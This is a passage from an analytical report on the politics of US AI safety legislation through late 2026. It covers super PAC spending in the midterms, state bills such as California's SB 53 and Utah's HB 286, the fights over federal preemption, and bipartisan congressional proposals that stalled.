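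But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. Republicans lost nine Senate seats, and a recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th House seat, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. A lifelong Democrat who was always going to vote against Trump's party could honestly tell a pollster that AI was a major factor in their vote, and so could a Republican who wants the United States to build AI faster than China. To estimate how many votes AI changed, researchers would need to compare people who backed Trump in 2024, switched in 2026 and cared about AI with similar people who cared less about it.

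There is little sign that voters punished candidates for being friendly to the AI industry. If they had, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan reports it, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First had spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost in a district redrawn to favor his party. This comparison is rough because it covers few races and many voters wouldn't have known who was funding whom, but it suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

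Ballot measures are better evidence than candidate elections of what voters think about data centres, because the question doesn't involve a candidate's party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. These votes were local, though, and someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

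At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats in California's legislature after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). In one primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million helping a moderate Democrat and attacking his union-backed rival. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a crypto billionaire. The moderate advanced from the primary and won the seat. Meta and Google, which paid for much of this campaign, are AI companies, but their spending moved votes between a moderate and a union-backed Democrat, not between parties.

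### A dispute within the parties, until the autumn

By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party. A Manhattan Democrat who followed the Bores race would have seen Democrats fighting other Democrats over AI. In Zaller's model, this is a mixed message, which gives voters no party line to adopt.

Outside the Bores race in Manhattan, both networks spent more on the Republican side than on the Democratic side. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. Public First's spending is more surprising, because it is allied with Anthropic, which Trump calls a radical left company. By 22 October, it had spent about $7.3 million in Republican contests and about $2.4 million on Democrats. Its transfer for Wiener and $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado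 narrowed the difference but did not reverse it.

Many voters would not have noticed any of this. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some of the AI networks' adverts in Texas didn't mention AI, so those adverts could hardly have linked it to either party.

Other money was much more partisan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Miller and colleagues report that the Brockmans gave $50 million, also mostly to help Republican campaigns. Democrats used this against Leading the Future. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged five House Democrats to disavow the network's endorsement because Trump's biggest technology backers funded the network. Although it was also funding Democrats, the network was becoming associated with Republicans because of its donors' politics.

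New groups made less effort to appeal to both sides. Trump's allies set up Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent more than $1 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan. Its advert in Kansas promoted AI and used a party cue against regulation, warning that the prominent left-wing politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit".

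Democrats sent the opposite cue after the election, when Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If politicians in both parties keep sending these cues, AI will be a more partisan issue in 2028 than it was in the 2026 primaries, and the super PACs' direct spending on candidates will be a small part of the reason.

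The winners' positions don't yet follow that pattern. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped, won the Florida governorship and backed state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million from Think Big, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received about $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to the network's position.

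## How state and federal AI safety bills fared

State legislators were writing rules for AI years before Trump attacked Anthropic, and they often agreed across party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied what makes a new issue partisan, looking at the years from 2019 to 2022. They surveyed state legislators and used hearings, speeches and votes to reconstruct the debates in four cases. The arguments resemble those over later safety bills, although none of the cases concerned catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

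They concluded that four things can trigger a party split:

- the definition of the problem, if it reopens an argument the parties already have, such as the one over racial bias
- the policy tool, if it demands much more than openness about the use of AI
- the people who speak for and against the bill, if they are each party's usual allies
- the policy area in which the bill sits, if the parties already disagree about it

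### Four early cases

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor and his supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called it speculative, and the bill narrowly got through committee. It passed unanimously after the sponsor dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and focused on letting the public inspect how it worked.

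A trade group for bail insurers helped write the Idaho bill because its members lose business when courts release people without bail. A business that wants a rule for selfish reasons, as David Sacks says Anthropic does, can evidently still help win votes from both parties.

Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool can affect party support for AI legislation. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess recorded interviews. A 2021 amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it included no enforcement provisions.

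Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, some of the Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance bill voted to restrict facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics had spoken or written in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses had opposed it. Including schools also made the bill less about policing, on which the parties have entrenched positions. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", in which sponsors choose the policy area where a bill will meet least resistance.

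They also warn that early agreement may be shallow. Republicans may accept a mild rule because it implicitly approves the use of AI, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards a stronger one. The agreement breaks down when someone proposes the stronger rule.

### What a 2% response rate allows

The researchers emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, or just under 2%. Nobody from California or Texas replied. The respondents resembled state legislators generally in sex and length of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. People who answer an unsolicited survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are, so the finding that 65% wanted to start regulating immediately is a poor estimate for legislators as a whole.

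Comparisons between the parties are more reliable, provided that interest in AI influenced who replied about equally in both. But only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the margin of error on the gap between them is up to 18 points. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. That is a gap of 6 points, but the real one could easily be 20.

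Some gaps between Democratic and Republican legislators were too wide to be due to chance. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. These legislators were already divided over military AI four years before Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline, so some of the division among voters in 2026 may also predate the dispute.

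A larger survey of local politicians suggests that greater attention to AI did not initially push the parties apart. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT brought AI to national attention. Support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the partisan gap from 32 to 16 percentage points. This fits the prediction that greater public attention helps regulation, at least while national leaders haven't taken clear sides.

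### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their models and disclose their safety protocols. The bill aimed to prevent people from using AI to disable the electric grid or build chemical weapons, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year after the veto.

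The voting records are in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Bill | Chamber | Date | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senate | 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | FastDemocracy |
| SB 1047 | Assembly | 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | FastDemocracy |
| SB 1047 | Senate, final version | 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | FastDemocracy |
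| SB 53 | Senate | 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | LegiScan |
| SB 53 | Assembly | 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | LegiScan |
| SB 53 | Senate, final version | 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | LegiScan |

Opposition to both bills grew as they advanced. No senator opposed SB 53 in the first vote, and only three missed it. Eight voted against the final version, so at least five of them had switched from yes to no.

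The senators who switched were also voting on a more demanding bill than the one they had supported. Newsom's experts had recommended transparency requirements in June, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and legislators amended the bill several times from July. The senators' reversal fits the Illinois pattern. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture can't have caused it, because he made the charge a month later.

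Senator Scott Wiener's office called the 2024 Assembly vote on SB 1047 bipartisan in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, though only two of the 48 members who supported the bill, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, were Republicans. Four of the 59 members listed as supporting SB 53 in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) were Republicans.

Republicans held 20 of the Assembly's 80 seats when it passed SB 53. Four of them voted for the bill and at most seven voted against it, so at least nine did not vote. A bill in California needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. Counting only the no votes therefore understates Republican resistance.

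The companies also took different positions on the two bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Elon Musk supported it and Dario Amodei had mixed feelings, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* noted that at least part of the industry approved of the new version. SB 53 won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had. Nine of these came from Democrats and two from Republicans, so if the companies' change of position affected the vote, it mainly affected Democrats.

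It is hard to give the companies sole credit, because voters had elected a new Assembly between the two bills and SB 53 differed from SB 1047. The most important change was that Newsom signed SB 53, which he could justify with a report from his own experts. KQED adds that prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, had worried that SB 1047 would offend large technology companies. The dispute over that bill was therefore partly among Democrats.

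New York's RAISE Act drew broader Republican support. The state Senate passed it 58 to 1 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. The funders of Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, only after the vote.

### Washington tries to stop the states

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Later that day, the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with no Democrats in favour and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The near-total party split over the bill therefore did not extend to its AI provision.

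Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban on state AI regulation favoured such regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it after an attempted compromise collapsed. The result was still a defeat for the technology companies that wanted the ban, and a success for Anthropic, which had opposed it.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It gave a task force at the Justice Department the job of contesting states' AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from any state whose rules on AI the administration considered "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. In 2026 Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA, a trade association for technology companies,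 had asked him to veto it.

The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but bills that were never introduced don't appear in any record. States had been active before the order. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Republican states were a better test of the president's influence, because legislators there had less partisan reason to defy him. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which resembled California's law. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent.

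On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back.

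The letter went out two weeks before Trump's order against Anthropic, so the White House was already opposing state safety rules before its dispute with Anthropic peaked. Fiefia defied the White House and still beat a sitting senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters had many other things to consider.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also wanted state rules on AI and objected to federal preemption. Byron Donalds, the Republican who will succeed him, backs state regulation too. In June, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states signed a letter opposing a draft federal bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years.

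### September 2026

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their own products. Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman then called for slower development. Gold (2026) had reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

Trump replied in a post on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and added that China had just promised not to stand in AI's way (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

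Trump's argument conflicts with Sacks's. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it, whereas Trump thinks regulation would ruin the companies asking for it. A Republican who heard both would be told that regulation is bad but get no consistent reason why. Trump was also dismissing a concern that Musk and Altman shared with Amodei, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain his reply.

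Republican leaders did not all follow him. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest, telling reporters that companies "can self-police". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was still working on a bill with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

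Democrats were divided too. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Lori Trahan's work on a bipartisan bill as an example of what the party was doing. Some of his colleagues disliked the bill because it would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She was not part of the Thune and Klobuchar talks at that point.

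Four bipartisan proposals were under discussion that month:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main rule | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers must publish safety frameworks; states lose some powers for three years | Commerce |
| AI evaluation bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The government tests advanced models | Energy |
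| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Powerful models must have an off switch, and officials can order shutdowns | Homeland Security |
| Senate Commerce draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Not yet public | Not yet public |

The choice of three different agencies looks like subsystem shopping at the federal level. Trahan defended her choice of the Commerce Department by saying it would work in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Hawley presented his bill as a more formal version of testing the administration was already doing, which let Republicans support it without criticising Trump. Neither his approach nor Trahan's won enough votes.

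The day after the president's post, Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, writing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." But Johnson had indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate Commerce talks divided two of the largest AI companies, and Anthropic, the company best known for demanding rules, was unexpectedly the sceptical one. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Senators therefore could not have treated "the AI companies" as having a single position on regulation.

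By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that their talks had stalled. Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump unveiled his voluntary accord with Amodei and five other executives the same day. The accord can't have caused the standstill, because the talks had already stalled, but it gave Republicans an alternative to legislation.

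Gold and Wu's report shows that companies tried to influence the content of the bill, but not that they changed anyone's vote. Senators never voted on the bill.

### Since the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills require 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

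Congress had passed none of the four safety proposals by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. They had considered mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and off switches. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

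One AI-related bill did advance. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill about building permits and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 20 of those votes came from Democrats and their allies. Nothing in the bill would prevent a dangerous model from being released.

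The Frontier Act moved away from the compromise that had made it bipartisan. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stronger state laws remain in force. She also wanted new rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

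At the same time, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined the Republican Moran in leading an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. Caucuses can't pass laws, but this one gives Republicans a way to work on safety without endorsing any company or bill.

Democrats must also decide who will write their legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special AI committee, but incoming committee chairs lobbied against a similar plan in the House to protect their powers. Cruz also opposed Hickenlooper's proposal, but said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

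### Did the president's stance split votes?

Congress had held no floor vote on any of the four proposals by early December, so nobody can yet compare votes from before and after Trump's September posts to test Frances Lee's theory that presidents push the parties apart.

In July 2025, nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the ban on state AI laws from the president's own budget bill, which counts against a strong version of the theory. But Trump had not made the ban a personal cause, and Republicans could oppose it without threatening the rest of the bill. He was much more explicit in opposing "guardrails" in 2026.

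The behaviour of individual Republicans is mixed evidence on whether they followed Trump's lead after his post. Hawley and Moran kept promoting their bills, and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating, but all four had committed themselves before the post, so they are a poor guide to Republicans who had not yet taken a position. Johnson had already played down the need for regulation on television the day before the post, so it is hard to say he was following Trump.

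A president can also stop a bill without causing a split vote. Utah's HB 286 had Republican support until the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader. In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, agreed with Trump.

Jeffries is expected to control the House agenda from January, and members may have to vote on the record. A party-line vote on Trahan's rewritten bill would be ambiguous. Many Republicans supported the original partly because it limited state laws, and they could reject the new version for removing that limit, whatever Trump thinks of it. Lieu and Moran's bill would be a better test of Lee's theory, provided its text stays much the same. If Republicans who had praised off switches before September voted against the bill after Trump opposed it, the theory would gain real support.

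### Delay without a party fight

Congress delayed partly because it had little time left before the midterms. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action as essentially shut by 16 September. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited the timetable and other legislation. But the calendar can't explain the whole delay, because AP still found no agreement a month after the election. By then Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they would have more votes in January.

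Preemption is a more persistent obstacle, and it divides people within each party. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that a company operating nationwide needs one set of rules, and that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's disputed assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

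Fiefia replied at the same event, "Three years is a lifetime in AI", and said that states must be able to respond to new dangers. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A compromise could divide responsibility this way, but it would not settle whether California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which he would leave to the federal government, or consumer protection, which he would leave to the states. The Frontier Act's sponsors risked losing Republican votes and industry support if they weakened preemption, but keeping it would alienate Democrats and safety groups.

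Competition with China has been an argument against safety rules, but it has also brought the parties together. Johnson warned in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead. Two months later, as lawmakers in both parties grew more worried about AI chip sales to China, he and Jeffries both supported adding limits on those sales to the annual defence bill.

After Huang resigned, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, so Republicans who backed the chip limits were supporting restrictions on a company whose leader the president had defended. The defence bill was not yet final in early December. If it passes with the chip limits, Congress will have imposed new rules on one of Trump's favoured AI companies before agreeing on any rules for the safety of AI models.
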